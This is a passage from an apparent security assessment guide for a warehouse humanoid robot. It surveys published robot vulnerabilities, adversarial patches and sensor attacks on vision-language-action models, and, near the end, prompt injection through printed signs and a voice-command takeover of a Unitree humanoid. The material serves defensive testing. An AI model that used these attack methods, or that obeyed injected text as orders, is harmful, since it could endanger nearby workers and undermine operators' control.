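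Unitree confirmed the flaw and released version 1.1.13 to fix it in February 2026. It also introduced stricter reviews of the programs users upload to its marketplace. Reviews make harmful programs harder to distribute, but a reviewer will eventually miss one, so the robot still needs to limit what any program can do.

The Vision 60's app contained encrypted Wi-Fi and remote-login credentials. The app has to decrypt these credentials to use them, so someone who studies a copy of the app can recover them too. INCIBE reports that the credentials gave an attacker full control of the robot. Researchers found that a modified copy of the newer app could join a live session without the operator noticing, and that an attacker on the local network could disconnect the operator and prevent them from regaining control. The assessor can test the humanoid for these weaknesses by starting a session on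 one phone and then trying to join or interrupt it from another.

### The cloud account

When the cloud receives a request about a robot, it should check the user's login and then whether that user has a right to that robot. Makers have repeatedly omitted the second check, including DJI and Shark for their vacuums and Unitree for the service that decrypted the G1's keys. Paganini notes that the same G1 key opened both the Bluetooth link and the video-call link, so the missing check weakened both connections.

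The maker can fix a cloud flaw for every owner at once. Unitree added its ownership check between 1 July and 6 August 2026, about two months after Laflamme reported the problem. Shark fixed its cloud permissions in July 2026 without owners having to install anything. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., the researcher who found Shark's flaw had watched one cloud region for 24 hours and seen about 674,000 serial numbers whose replies matched the vulnerable feature. He had tested the takeover only on vacuums he had bought.

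Flaws in a robot's firmware take longer to remove than flaws in the cloud, because each owner has to install the update. The assessor can test the cloud with two accounts, one linked to the humanoid and one not, by trying every function from the unlinked account, which should have no access. The test needs the maker's permission because it runs on the maker's servers.

### The update channel

A software update can replace the programs that carry out all the other checks, so the robot should install only files that the maker has signed. The maker signs files with a private key that it keeps to itself, and the robot verifies the signatures with a matching public key, which cannot create them. An attacker who takes a robot apart therefore won't find a key that can sign updates.

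Unitree relied on encryption to protect its firmware updates, but its robots have to hold the key material needed to decrypt them. Someone who extracts that material can alter an update, and the robot will still trust it, according to the US government's vulnerability database (NVD, 2026). The flaw appeared to affect every product that Unitree offered on 26 February 2026, and the record lists no fixed version. At that date, nobody had publicly documented a way to get an altered update onto a robot without the owner's knowledge. The danger is greater for a robot whose owner downloads firmware from unofficial sites, or whose technician brings it on a laptop.

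Signing updates would not by itself stop an attacker from installing an old version with known flaws, because the maker's signature on it is still valid. Laflamme's team used a community recovery script to put version 1.1.7 on their Go2 in the same week that Unitree asked them to test 1.1.11. A robot can refuse any version older than the one it has, but then the owner cannot go back if an update makes the robot walk badly.

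An attacker can also keep control of a robot after the flaw that let them in is fixed. Makris told IEEE Spectrum that someone who took over a Unitree robot could hide a program in its start-up routine and disable later updates without the owner noticing. If a robot may already have been exposed, the assessor should ask the maker for a full reinstallation and a way to verify it, because the version number on the screen may be false.

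### What the robot sends out

The data a robot sends out can reveal private information or trade secrets, and the same connections may carry commands back to it. The robot should send only what its owner has agreed to, and it should verify that the server belongs to the maker.

On 9 September 2025, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues spent ten minutes recording the data a G1 was about to send, before the robot encrypted it. The robot addressed its regular status reports, each about 4.5 kilobytes, to servers located in China according to IEEE Spectrum. The reports contained battery data, the robot's orientation, the torque and temperature of every joint, the status of its software services, and its processor and memory use.

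It is unclear how much more the robot sends. The abstract of Mayoral-Vilches's full report on the G1 lists sound and images among the transmitted data. The shorter paper describes software for sending video to the cloud, but says that a limited inspection could not confirm that the robot used these channels for surveillance. It also reports traffic of about 1.03 megabits a second on one connection and 0.39 on another. A 4.6-kilobyte report every five minutes would need only about 120 bits a second, less than 1/8,000 of the rate on the faster connection. The measurements may have caught short bursts, or the connections may have carried data that the recording missed.

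A buyer can narrow this down by measuring the volume of traffic over a whole day, even if the traffic is encrypted. The status reports alone would add up to about 1.3 megabytes, while a steady 1.03 megabits a second would come to about 11 gigabytes.

The researchers also found that the G1's video client and chat service did not verify the server's certificate, which proves its identity. Someone who controls the network between the robot and the internet, for example by using UniBLEed's method to move the robot to a hostile hotspot, could therefore pose as Unitree's server. The chat connection carries control messages as well as conversations.

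Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues nonetheless call the G1's security the most mature they have seen in a commercial robot. Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE Spectrum that researchers concentrate on Unitree partly because its robots are affordable and easy to buy. This focus helps explain why so many published flaws are in Unitree's products.

### Which flaws have fixes

| Flaw | Access the attacker needs | Effect | Fix, as of early December 2026 |
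|---|---|---|---|
| UniPwn, several Unitree models | Bluetooth range | Root access | Unitree announced most fixes in September 2025 |
| UniBLEed over Bluetooth, G1 EDU | Bluetooth range, plus the robot's key or a linked account | Root access | Cloud repaired; firmware 1.5.5.0 reportedly blocks the attack |
| UniBLEed over the network, G1 EDU | Same local network | Root access | Unitree prepared patches; no independent confirmation |
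| Go2 middleware | Same local network | Root access | Standard edition closed; EDU edition likely to stay open |
| Go2 phone app | The app's stored programs | Root access | Version 1.1.13 |
| Unitree firmware updates | A way to get a file installed | Robot trusts altered firmware | None listed |
| PolyScope 5 | Network access to an enabled service | Control of the arm's computer | Version 5.25.1 |
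| Vision 60, 2025 and 2026 | Radio link, internal Wi-Fi, a port or the app | Control of the robot | None reported |

Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that Unitree released firmware 1.5.5.0 on 1 September 2026, five days after Laflamme's disclosure, but Laflamme has not checked whether it works. An owner who cannot test the firmware should treat the Bluetooth flaw as unfixed. INCIBE's records show no known exploitation of any of the six Vision 60 flaws.

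Buyers can also judge a maker by how it treats people who report flaws. According to BeyondMachines (2025), Makris and Finisterre tried to reach Unitree through LinkedIn, GitHub and numerous email addresses, and went public after about four months. Unitree answered Laflamme's first message about the Go2 within a day, reproduced both flaws within three weeks and opened an official reporting programme in November 2025. It later paid him $5,000 for the two UniBLEed attacks. Makers that ask for confidential reports also need to control who can read them. During the Go2 work, someone passed Laflamme's confidential report outside the company, and a researcher elsewhere posted it on X before there was a full fix.

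Universal Robots handled the PolyScope flaw better than the makers in the other cases handled theirs. Vera Mens of the security company Claroty reported the flaw privately, CISA and a US coordination centre handled the communication, and Universal Robots published the affected versions, the fixed version and temporary protections together. Owners of the Vision 60 got two advisories nine months apart, with six flaws and no fix. The purchase contract for the humanoid should require a published list of which firmware version fixes each flaw, and should state how many years the maker will provide security updates.

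### What the defences cost

**Network segmentation** means putting the robots on their own network, behind a firewall that allows only the connections their work requires. The bin-moving humanoid needs tasks from the warehouse's scheduling software and little else. Segmentation would block the laptop attack and also protect the robot from attackers who take over other factory equipment through its flaws. Help Net Security's *Attackers exploit critical Node-RED flaw to deploy Linux bot and backdoors (CVE-2026-58115)* (2026) reports that attackers began exploiting a flaw in Node-RED, an automation tool built into some Siemens devices, more than two months after Siemens had disclosed it. The Hacker News' *Critical CODESYS Flaw Lets Hackers Take Over Industrial Controllers Without a Password* (2026) describes a flaw in CODESYS, software used in industrial controllers, that affects 26 products,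 only 13 of which have fixes.

Someone has to maintain the firewall rules, and staff have to open a connection for the maker's remote support and updates to work. A wrong rule could also block a stop request, which is one reason to keep the humanoid's stop signal on its own radio link. Segmentation does not stop Bluetooth attacks, and it would not cover the Vision 60's separate mobile-phone connection. Robots on the same segment can still infect each other unless the firewall separates them too.

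**Running fewer services** is usually cheaper. Universal Robots lets owners disable the Dashboard Server on a settings screen, or restrict it to named machines. Owners whose other equipment uses the service to start or stop the arm should test the whole production cell after turning it off. On Unitree's G1, a master program supervises 26 background services. Mayoral-Vilches recommends isolated Wi-Fi and disabling Bluetooth on Unitree robots, but he told IEEE Spectrum, "You need to hack the robot to secure it for real." Owners should not have to do this, since changing the robot's software themselves may invalidate the safety tests done on it. Some makers are taking on more of the work. Mattalian reports in *Universal Robots Embeds New Accessibility Features, Cybersecurity Platforms* (2026) that Universal Robots is building security features into its newest robots and software.

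If each robot has a **unique key**, a key taken from one machine won't open the others. The maker has to generate the keys in the factory, store them safely and issue a new one when a technician replaces a computer board. The key store then becomes a target. In UniBLEed, Unitree's robots had unique keys, but the company's own cloud leaked them.

**Signed firmware** takes the robot little time to verify, since it needs to check an update only at installation and perhaps at each start. Protecting the maker's private key for as long as the robots are in service is harder. Attackers who get the key can sign updates for the whole fleet, and if the maker loses it, no one can update the robots. Signing can also lock out owners who want to repair a robot after its maker has stopped supporting it, so a buyer may want the contract to cover that case.

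**Authenticated middleware** would address the open motor channel. ROS 2 can use the optional security extension of the DDS standard. Each program gets a certificate that proves its identity and a signed list of the channels it may read or write. When two programs connect, they verify each other's certificates and agree on keys. The sender then attaches to each message a short code computed with the shared key, and the receiver discards messages whose code is wrong. An attacker without the key cannot compute this code, whereas anyone can compute a plain checksum. Adding encryption would hide the camera and microphone data.

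Each authentication code takes processor time at both ends and makes the message slightly longer. The delay depends on the computer, the message size and the settings, so the assessor has to measure it on the actual robot. A G1 controller that sends joint commands at 200 Hz has 5 milliseconds per cycle for all its work, including network communication. The slowest messages matter more than the average, because a single late correction can arrive while the robot is shifting its weight. Joint commands are small, but images and LiDAR scans are large, so encrypting everything could take time from the balance controller if they share a processor. Authenticating the commands first, and encrypting sensor data on a separate processor, would reduce that risk.

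Upkeep may be the larger burden. Every new program needs a certificate and permissions, and developers who turn off the checks while debugging may forget to turn them back on. Certificates also expire. If the balance controller's certificate expired while the humanoid was walking and the motors then ignored its commands, the robot would fall. The robot should check expiry dates before it stands up, not start if one is close, and keep accepting commands on connections it has already verified until it has stopped safely.

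Even well-managed certificates cannot protect the robot from an attacker with root access to the computer that holds the keys, because that attacker can sign commands as the real controller. Authentication would stop the hijacked laptop, but not UniPwn. The humanoid needs the set-up fixes, the middleware checks, and a stop that does not depend on the computer they protect.

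## Testing cameras, other sensors and learned perception

The humanoid's policy plans from camera images. If it misreads the scene, the robot can swing a bin into a worker even when its connections are secure and every onboard computer works as designed.

The assessor has to separate three causes of perception errors, because each needs a different repair. Ordinary failures happen without an attacker, as when sunlight from a loading door washes out the image, dust settles on the lens, a bin hides a worker, or the robot meets an object unlike anything in its training data. In sensor interference, someone aims light, sound or radio waves at the sensor so that it records the wrong thing. In an adversarial patch attack, the camera correctly records a printed pattern that someone designed to make the model err. Cleaning the lens does nothing against a patch, and retraining the model may do little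 when a laser has blinded the camera.

### Failure without an attacker

In November 2023 an industrial robot at a pepper-sorting plant in South Korea crushed a man in his forties to death. He worked for a robotics company and was checking the robot's sensor before a test run. A police official told the Associated Press that the robot was a simple box-stacking machine without AI, and that camera footage showed the man approaching it with a box in his hands, which probably triggered it. Yonhap, the South Korean news agency, reported instead that the robot had mistaken him for a box of vegetables, and news outlets abroad repeated this.

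If the official was right, the sensor worked as intended, because it was meant to detect boxes and the man was holding one. The machine apparently had no separate way to detect him, and it still had power while he worked within its reach. The case suggests testing the bin-moving humanoid with a dummy that stands at the rack holding a bin, which a list of common obstacles would probably omit.

A change in lighting alone can make a VLA fail. Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, trained a small open model called SmolVLA on LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated tabletop tasks that most VLA attack studies use. They then lit each run with a spotlight, setting its colour, height and brightness at random rather than to exploit a weakness in the model. Success fell from 81% to 15% in one group of tasks, from 89% to 8% in another and from 58% to 22% in a third, with 500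 runs in each. These spotlights are harsher than most warehouse lighting, so the humanoid would probably not fail this often on an ordinary day.

An unfamiliar object in view can have a similar effect. In *VLAGuard* (2026), a randomly patterned patch raised the average failure rate of the open model OpenVLA from 23% to 50%, and that of a later version, OpenVLA-OFT, from 3% to 20%. In *One Patch, Many Policies* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), adding a 25 cm square of random colours to the simulated scenes of five robot policies reduced average success by 7 to 33 percentage points, depending on the policy. A poster that is harmless to one maker's robot might therefore be a serious problem for another's.

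### Interference with the sensor

A camera turns light into an electrical signal, converts the signal into numbers and corrects the image in software. An attacker can disturb each of these steps. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Phantom Menace*, a study presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, tested six ways to do so:

- A strong laser can saturate the camera's sensor.
- A projector can add a false image to the scene.
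- A flickering laser can draw coloured stripes, because many cameras record an image row by row.
- Electromagnetic interference with the camera's data connection can corrupt the colours.
- The same kind of interference can also join parts of different frames.
- In a camera that corrects for shaking, ultrasound can make the motion sensor report movement that isn't happening, and the correction then blurs a sharp image.

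Two further attacks target the microphone. One drowns out the user's speech and the other adds a false command.

The attacker in this study knows nothing about the model, its training data or the type of sensor, but needs the right equipment and, for the lasers, a clear line to the lens. Lu and colleagues worked out what each attack does to a sensor from their own recordings or earlier published work, then simulated the effects at three strengths. They tested four VLAs on four groups of LIBERO tasks, then used the settings they had found to attack a real Franka Panda arm that used two cameras and a microphone. The models' vulnerability varied by model, task and attack. The team scored every attack by whether the arm completed its task, and even the false voice command only told the arm not to move, so the results do not show how often interference would make a robot move dangerously.

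An attacker may need only an ordinary lamp. In simulation, Watanabe and colleagues used a search program to adjust their spotlight's colour, brightness, height and beam to make SmolVLA perform as badly as possible. Success fell to 0% in all three groups of tasks, and the arm strayed as much as 115 cm from its normal path. The humanoid passes within a metre of the workers, so an error that large could make it hit one of them with the bin.

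Authenticating the camera's messages protects them on the robot's internal network but does not stop these attacks. As Li and colleagues point out, a physical signal corrupts the data before any digital processing, so the camera would sign the false image. A shutter that exposes the whole image at once should prevent the laser stripes, and shielding the camera's cable reduces radio interference. Software can check for saturated areas, missing lines and frames that do not match those from a second camera. False readings of the robot's own tilt or joint position are a separate danger, because they reach the balance controller directly.

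### How an adversarial patch works

An attacker makes a patch by solving an optimisation problem, which in simplified form is

maximise over p: E[ d( π(x ⊕ T(p)), a ) ]

Here p is the pattern, x is a camera image of a scene, and a is the correct action in that scene. T randomly varies how the pattern looks to the camera, for example by turning, shrinking or darkening it, and ⊕ places the result in the image. The policy π computes an action from the altered image, and d measures how far this action is from a. E is the average over many scenes and random changes. The attacker starts with random colours, calculates which small change to each pixel would raise the average, makes those changes and repeats. To produce a chosen movement, the attacker instead minimises the distance to that movement.

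Optimising the patch for its average effect over varied images makes it usable in the physical world, because a pattern optimised for a single image could stop working as soon as the camera or the light moved. Liu and colleagues varied rotation, brightness and contrast, and also calculated how the pattern would look in perspective from two cameras and which objects would cover part of it.

The choice of d matters too. Taowen Wang, Cheng Han and colleagues attacked OpenVLA, which describes each arm movement with seven numbers, in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2024, presented at ICCV 2025). The model divides the range of each number into 256 steps, so an error of one step barely changes the movement. Their most effective attack therefore pushes the numbers towards the far end of their ranges.

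Some of the resulting patterns looked like the joints of a robot arm. Jiahao Wang, Han Xu and Ming Li (2026) found a likely reason in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*. The numerical features that OpenVLA's visual encoder computed at the patch's location resembled those of the robot itself, and the model behaved as if the scene contained a second arm. Every task requires a policy to locate its own arm, which helps explain why one patch can disrupt tasks that the attacker never saw. Written words that the model treats as instructions, and triggers planted during training, also enter through the camera but exploit other weaknesses.

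Physical patches are harder to make than digital ones. In a digital test, the attacker edits the image directly, so the pattern always has the right colours and position. A real patch has to be printed, and printers cannot reproduce every colour. The robot's arm may also cover it. According to the survey *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), a physical patch must also work despite changes in angle, distance and light, the robot's motion and the camera's automatic exposure. The survey considers the real-world evidence weaker than the digital evidence.

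### What the patch studies measured

The strongest adversarial patch that Taowen Wang and colleagues tested raised OpenVLA's average failure rate in simulation from 23.5% to 100%. In 100 trials of grasping, placing and handling objects with a real UR10e industrial arm and one fixed camera, the attack succeeded just over 43% of the time. The paper's main text gives no failure rate for the real arm without the patch, so the arm may have failed in some of those trials anyway.

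In 2026 other teams reduced what the attacker needs. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026), Xiaofei Wang, Mingliang Han and colleagues assumed that the attacker sees only the first frames of a run and has some information from inside the model. Generating a patch took about 50 seconds on one graphics processor. They printed patches 18 cm wide and mounted them in a real arm's workspace, roughly facing the overhead camera. In 50 trials per condition, the success rate fell from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another. The arm already failed 42% of the time on the second task, so the patch accounts for 50 percentage points of the 92% failure rate.

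In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Han, Yao and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make patches that look like ordinary pictures. The patches made OpenVLA fail in 86% of simulated runs, and the method needs access only to the actions that the model outputs. By default it uses 204,800 queries to the model for each patch, so limiting queries would make the attack harder unless the attacker has a copy of the model. On a real Franka arm, the robot froze when the team put the printed patch in view, resumed when they removed it, and froze again when they put it back. They don't report how many trials they ran for this demonstration.

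Liu and colleagues optimised their patches on one model and tested them in simulation on four others. Average success on these four was 93% to 99% without patches. It fell to between 24% and 50% with the optimised patches, compared with 76% to 92% with random colours.

| Study | What the attacker needs | Real robot | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taowen Wang and colleagues | Full access to a related open model | UR10e arm, 100 trials | Failed task |
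| Xiaofei Wang and colleagues | Some internal information and the first frames of a run | ROKAE arm, 50 trials per condition | Failed task |
| Han and colleagues | Full access, or many queries to the model | Franka arm, demonstration only | Failed task, with a separate measure of the chosen action |
| Liu and colleagues | Full access to one model, none to the target | Printed patches disrupted a robot | Failed task, with a check of which object the robot mishandled |
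| Lu and colleagues | Interference equipment, no knowledge of the model | Franka Panda arm | Failed task |
| Watanabe and colleagues | A lamp and many simulated runs of the model | SO-101 arm, 40 or 80 trials | Failed task, with distance off course in simulation |

Two of these papers, by Taowen Wang's and Han's teams, label some simulation results "physical". The teams use the word for patches that they made on a model trained with recordings of real robots. Han and colleagues' "physical" figure of 79.3% comes from simulation, not from a test on a real arm.

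Task failure is also a poor measure of danger, because an arm that stops and an arm that hits someone both count as one failure. Han and colleagues come closest to measuring an attacker's control over the robot. They counted the share of time steps in which the arm did what the attacker had chosen, such as staying still. That share was 82% with full access to the model, 67% with access only to its outputs, and 25% without a patch. Liu and colleagues could choose which object the robot mishandled by placing the same patch under it. In 87% of the failed runs with one version of their patch, the robot still handled the other object correctly. An attacker with that kind of control could choose which bin a robot mishandles, but not necessarily where the bin lands.

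The evidence on whether patches transfer between models is mixed. In *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025), one pattern worked across several models, tasks and viewpoints. But when Han and colleagues tried the same method on π0-FAST, the model failed in 26% of runs, barely more than the 21% with a harmless picture. Liu and colleagues found a stronger effect on the related model π0, which succeeded in 49% of runs, compared with 76% for random colours. Placement may explain part of the difference, because Liu and colleagues put the patches under an object the robot had to handle, while Han and colleagues put theirs in a corner of the image. Some attacks cannot transfer directly. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) explains that Taowen Wang and colleagues' main attack depends on how OpenVLA encodes movements as steps.

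None of this shows what a patch would do to a walking humanoid. The UR10e, ROKAE, Franka and SO-101 arms worked at a fixed station, while the humanoid's head camera sways with every step and approaches the rack from different directions. This movement could weaken a patch, but an attacker could also include swaying in the average used to optimize it, so the assessor has to test the patch on the robot.

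### A test protocol

1. **Define a harmful event before testing.** For the humanoid, it could be that the hand or bin comes within 20 cm of a worker's position, or that the robot falls. Record failed tasks separately.
2. **Use dummies in place of the workers,** some of them crouching, half hidden or holding a bin.
3. **Run the normal scene first as a baseline.** Then add low sun, dim light, dust on the lens, a blocked view and unfamiliar objects.
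4. **Test a printed sheet without an optimised pattern, then an adversarial patch of the same size in the same places.** The difference between them is the effect of the design.
5. **Test sensor interference in a laboratory** with trained staff and eye protection, because lasers can injure people.
6. **Mix the order of the conditions, and change the positions of bins and dummies between runs.** A hundred repeats of the same scene are much weaker evidence than a hundred different scenes.
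7. **Fix the number of runs in advance and report every one,** with a confidence interval.

A confidence interval shows how much of a result could be due to chance. If Taowen Wang and colleagues' attack succeeded in exactly 43 of 100 trials, the 95% confidence interval would be about 34% to 53%.

A perfect result has an interval too. Suppose that the humanoid causes no harmful event in 100 runs. If the true rate of harm per run is p, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)^100. The largest p that would still produce this result 5% of the time satisfies

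(1 − p)^100 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.0295.

If 100 test runs produce no harmful events, the assessor can say with 95% confidence only that the rate of such events is below about 3%. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs. A single harmful event in the 100 runs would raise it to about 4.7%.

The humanoid passes the workers about once a minute, or 480 times in an eight-hour shift. At a rate of 3%, it would cause a harmful event about 14 times per shift. Lowering the limit to 1% takes 299 runs without a harmful event. Lowering it to 0.1% takes 2,995, and that limit would still allow about one event every two shifts. Showing a rate below one in a million would take about three million clean runs, or nearly six years at one run a minute, day and night. Any change to the model could make the earlier runs irrelevant.

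This calculation also assumes that the test conditions resemble those where the robot works. That is reasonable for glare and dust if the assessor samples them fairly, but an attacker looks for the worst condition instead of drawing one at random. In Watanabe and colleagues' first group of tasks, 15% of runs succeeded under random lights and none under the optimised one. Testing 100 random flyers likewise gives almost no information about the effect of an optimised flyer, so for attacks the assessor should report the strongest one found and how much time and access it took to find.

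### Which defences hold up

Simple input checks do little to stop these attacks. Some compress or blur each image to destroy the attack pattern before it reaches the model. Xiaofei Wang and colleagues tested both methods, and their attack still succeeded in 79% of runs with compression and 80% with blurring, compared with 81% without a defence. Han and colleagues' patches still worked after strong compression, and 90% of OpenVLA's runs failed.

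Other checks look for signs of a patch, such as unusually busy texture. Jiahao Wang and colleagues compared five checks that use only the image. They measured each by the probability that an attacked image gets a higher alarm score than a clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Several checks did well against noisy patches, but four of the five scored between 0.50 and 0.53 on OpenVLA when the team added a natural-looking picture of a second robot arm to the scene.

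**Robust training** means training the model on disturbed images. Lu and colleagues mixed images from sensor attacks into the training data and report better resistance with no loss of performance on clean images. But the model can also learn to ignore information it needs. Watanabe and colleagues trained SmolVLA with strong random changes of colour. In simulation, it then resisted the spotlights almost completely, because it had largely learned to ignore colour. On a real arm that had to choose between a red and a blue ball, its success rate was at most 48.8%, compared with 78.8% for the model without this training. A humanoid trained this way might take the wrong bin when the labels differ only in colour.

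To fix this, the team varied brightness, saturation, contrast and sharpness but not hue. Success on the colour task rose to 95.0% in normal light and 88.8% under the spotlight, with 80 trials in each condition. On a task that did not depend on colour, success under the spotlight reached only 67.5%. After any robust training, an assessor should repeat all the ordinary tests, including tests of abilities the training was not meant to change.

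**Comparing the camera with the joint sensors** is more promising. A patch can make the model see the arm in the wrong place, but the joint sensors still measure its actual position. Jiahao Wang and colleagues use the joint angles, the arm's known shape and the camera's position to calculate where the arm should appear in the image. They compare this with the places where the model's visual features look like a robot, and a large distance between the two raises an alarm. The software then hides the suspicious parts of the image from the model until the distance shrinks. On a real arm, 19 of 20 runs succeeded without a patch, 5 of 20 with a patch, and 16 of 20 with a patch and the defence. With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval for the last success rate is about 58% to 92%.

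Defences often fail once the attacker knows about them, because the attacker can optimise the attack to evade them too. Jiahao Wang and colleagues tested their defence against this by making patches that also kept its alarm score low. The patches that avoided detection did little more damage than random noise. This is encouraging, but the designers of a defence may not look for its weaknesses as hard as an attacker would, and they ran the test in simulation against a single model. They also acknowledge that their check can miss a patch that changes how the model sees a bin but not how it sees the arm. On the humanoid, the check would also need accurate readings from the neck joints, because the camera moves.

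False alarms could also be a problem. If the humanoid checks 2.5 images a second, one for each new plan, it checks 72,000 images in an eight-hour shift. If 1% of clean images set off the alarm, there would be about 720 false alarms per shift. The assessor should ask for the false-alarm rate at the chosen threshold and find out what the robot does when an alarm goes off.

Certified defences aim for a stronger guarantee. Jiahao Wang and colleagues describe one, CertVLA, that hides different parts of the image in turn and checks whether the resulting actions agree. This requires running the VLA several times for each decision, and there is barely time to run a large model once.

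**A different type of sensor**, such as LiDAR, can protect workers even when the robot's policy makes a mistake. LiDAR detects a printed sheet as a flat surface whatever its colours, and a person as an obstacle whether or not any model recognises them. A second camera of the same type would help if one lens is dirty, but the same glare or adversarial patch can affect both. However, LiDAR may barely detect glass, dust can register as an obstacle, and attackers can interfere with the signal.

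How the sensor is connected matters as much as which sensor is chosen. If the LiDAR data only go into the VLA, the model may give them little weight, and a patch could still mislead it. A separate program should slow or stop the robot whenever the LiDAR detects something too close, regardless of the policy's output. This will cause some unnecessary stops, for instance when dust drifts past. The program also needs a computer that does not share the policy's faults, and Ding and colleagues could not show that their own LiDAR stop met this condition.

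**Controlling the scene** costs little and needs no change to the robot. Blinds on the loading door and regular lens cleaning reduce ordinary failures. The area around the bins deserves the most attention when guarding against patches. When Liu and colleagues moved their patches from under the target object to other places on the table, average success rose from 24–50% to 50–91%, depending on the model and the place. Staff could therefore check the labels on bins and racks at the start of each shift and remove any that they did not put there.

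## Deciding whose commands the robot obeys

Ordinary words on a bin label can mislead a robot that reads, because it may treat them as an order. VicOne points out that a robot with no broken parts can become unsafe by following the wrong instruction. Robot makers want their machines to take more instructions in ordinary language. Unitree's chief executive, Wang Xingxing, hopes that a robot will complete 80% of tasks through voice or text commands, according to RTHK's *Unitree boss says 'ChatGPT moment' closer for industry* (2026).

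For each way of instructing the robot, the assessor asks what evidence the robot gets about who is giving the order (authentication) and whether it then checks that this person is allowed to order that action (authorisation).

### Who can give an order

| Channel | Evidence of who is giving the order | Who else might use it |
|---|---|---|
| Phone app | Login, and a link between account and robot | Someone who steals an account or a live session |
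| Radio remote control | Pairing between remote and robot | Anyone in radio range, if the pairing is weak |
| Teach pendant | Possession of the device, sometimes a key or password | Anyone who picks it up |
| Scheduling software | Login or certificate, if the maker supports one | Anyone who controls that software |
| Developer interfaces | Password, if there is one | Anyone on the same network |
| Speech | None, unless the robot recognises voices | Anyone within earshot |
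| Gestures | None, unless the robot recognises faces | Anyone in view |
| Text in the scene | None | Anyone who can put up a sign |

Engineers program an industrial arm with a handheld panel called a teach pendant. When they work beside the arm in manual mode, it normally moves only while they hold a switch on the pendant half-pressed, and it stops if they let go or squeeze hard. The switch doesn't identify the person holding the pendant, but it does require someone to be there, which a spoken command does not.

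The G1's remote control offers little protection, although a separate device looks safer than speech. In December 2025 researchers from DARKNAVY, a security company based in Singapore and Shanghai, presented their work on the robot at the Chaos Communication Congress in Hamburg. heise's *39C3* reports that the radio link had no encryption and only very weak authentication, and that the team controlled a G1 without ever touching it or knowing its pairing password. Unitree replied that it could fix this only in its next generation of hardware. Owners of current robots therefore cannot rely on an update, and should ask whether they can turn off the radio receiver.

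Developer interfaces are easy to overlook. A robotics engineer explains in *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn* (Qiao, 2025) that most of Unitree's quadrupeds went to research, education and consumers, and that they often shipped with remote login and low-level control switched on. Car makers usually turn such functions off in finished products, but a company that moves a research robot into a warehouse has to turn them off itself.

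### Why a language model can take a sign for an order

An ordinary control program keeps orders and sensor data in separate fields, so a camera image can never end up in the order field. A VLA has no such separation. As Li and colleagues describe, it joins the features of the camera image and the words of the instruction into one sequence of numerical units called tokens. The language model then updates each token by mixing in information from the others. In simplified form,

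new token i = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ vⱼ

where vⱼ is the content of token j and wᵢⱼ is the weight that the model gives it. The sum runs over image tokens and instruction tokens alike. The model computes the weights in a way it learned in training, and no rule sets them to zero when an image happens to contain an order. Such a rule would be hard to write, because the model needs the same image tokens to find the bin. Training can make the model favour the operator's words, but that is a tendency and not a guarantee.

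VicOne's robot dog, which switched from a heart gesture to a fighting pose when it saw a flyer, may have mistaken text for an order in this way. According to iThome, VicOne's chief executive attributed the change to the language model's strong tendency to follow language, including commands that the owner never gave. But the flyer lay in front of the picture that prompted the heart, so the dog may have changed its behaviour partly because it could no longer see that picture properly. A flyer of the same size with neutral text would have separated the two causes, but iThome mentions no such trial.

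In *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) photographed a table with fruit, vegetables and three coloured baskets, with a printed note below the baskets. They asked three vision-language models to plan where a robot arm should put a piece of fruit. A neutral note never produced an outcome that an attacker wanted, while twenty misleading notes did so in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B.

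No robot moved in this study. Each model answered 1,800 times, but these were ten repeats of 180 combinations of note, scene and command, with randomness set to its minimum, so the number of independent tests is closer to 180.

Notes written as messages from an operator or a safety system worked in 57% to 80% of trials on GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on the command, while notes that looked like ordinary labels never worked. The attacks succeeded more often when the operator's command spelled out the whole sorting rule (31.8% on GPT-4o and 41.2% on Gemini), partly because a note could then replace the rule.

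The model's written explanation mentioned the note in 99.9% of the successful attacks, and Samarakoon and colleagues conclude that the models read the note and knowingly deferred to it. The evidence for "knowingly" is weaker than the percentage suggests, because the answer format put the choice before the explanation, and a model can justify a choice it made for other reasons. Their account of Qwen's low rate matters more to a buyer. In about 80% of the failed attacks on Qwen, its explanation did not mention the note, so a larger or more conspicuous sign might work better on it.

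An attacker can also search for better wording. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026) describes CHAI, a project that uses generative AI to improve the words on a sign and then adjusts the sign's position, colour and size. Success rates reached 95.5% for drones tracking an object, 81.8% for driverless cars and 68.1% for drones choosing a landing place. The drones were simulated and the driving tests used photographs, but printed signs also overrode the navigation of a small robotic car in a university corridor. The signs worked in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English, so the workers beside the humanoid may not be able to read the sign that misdirects it.

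A misleading sign might affect even robots that never see it. In *When Prompts Control Robots*, Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026) studied a simulated kitchen where a single call to a language model chose the next action for every robot. When they added misleading text to one robot's observations, the attack could spread to the others. Giving each robot its own call made the attack succeed less often but did not prevent it. They put the text directly into the observations instead of showing it to a camera, so their success rates are an upper limit for attacks that use real signs. The results are still a reason for a warehouse with twenty humanoids not to plan for all of them in one call.

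### A humanoid taken over by voice

At GEEKCON, a hacking competition in Shanghai, DARKNAVY's researchers took over a Unitree humanoid by talking to it. According to Fanatical Futurist's *Cascading Chinese cyber attack uses a single voice command* (2025), they then used it to compromise a second, offline robot in less than three minutes. On command, the hacked robot walked up to a mannequin and punched it to the ground. The blog says the attack spread through NFC, which works over a few centimetres, but this is probably wrong, since the team's own account of its research lists Bluetooth, the LoRa radio protocol and Wi-Fi instead.

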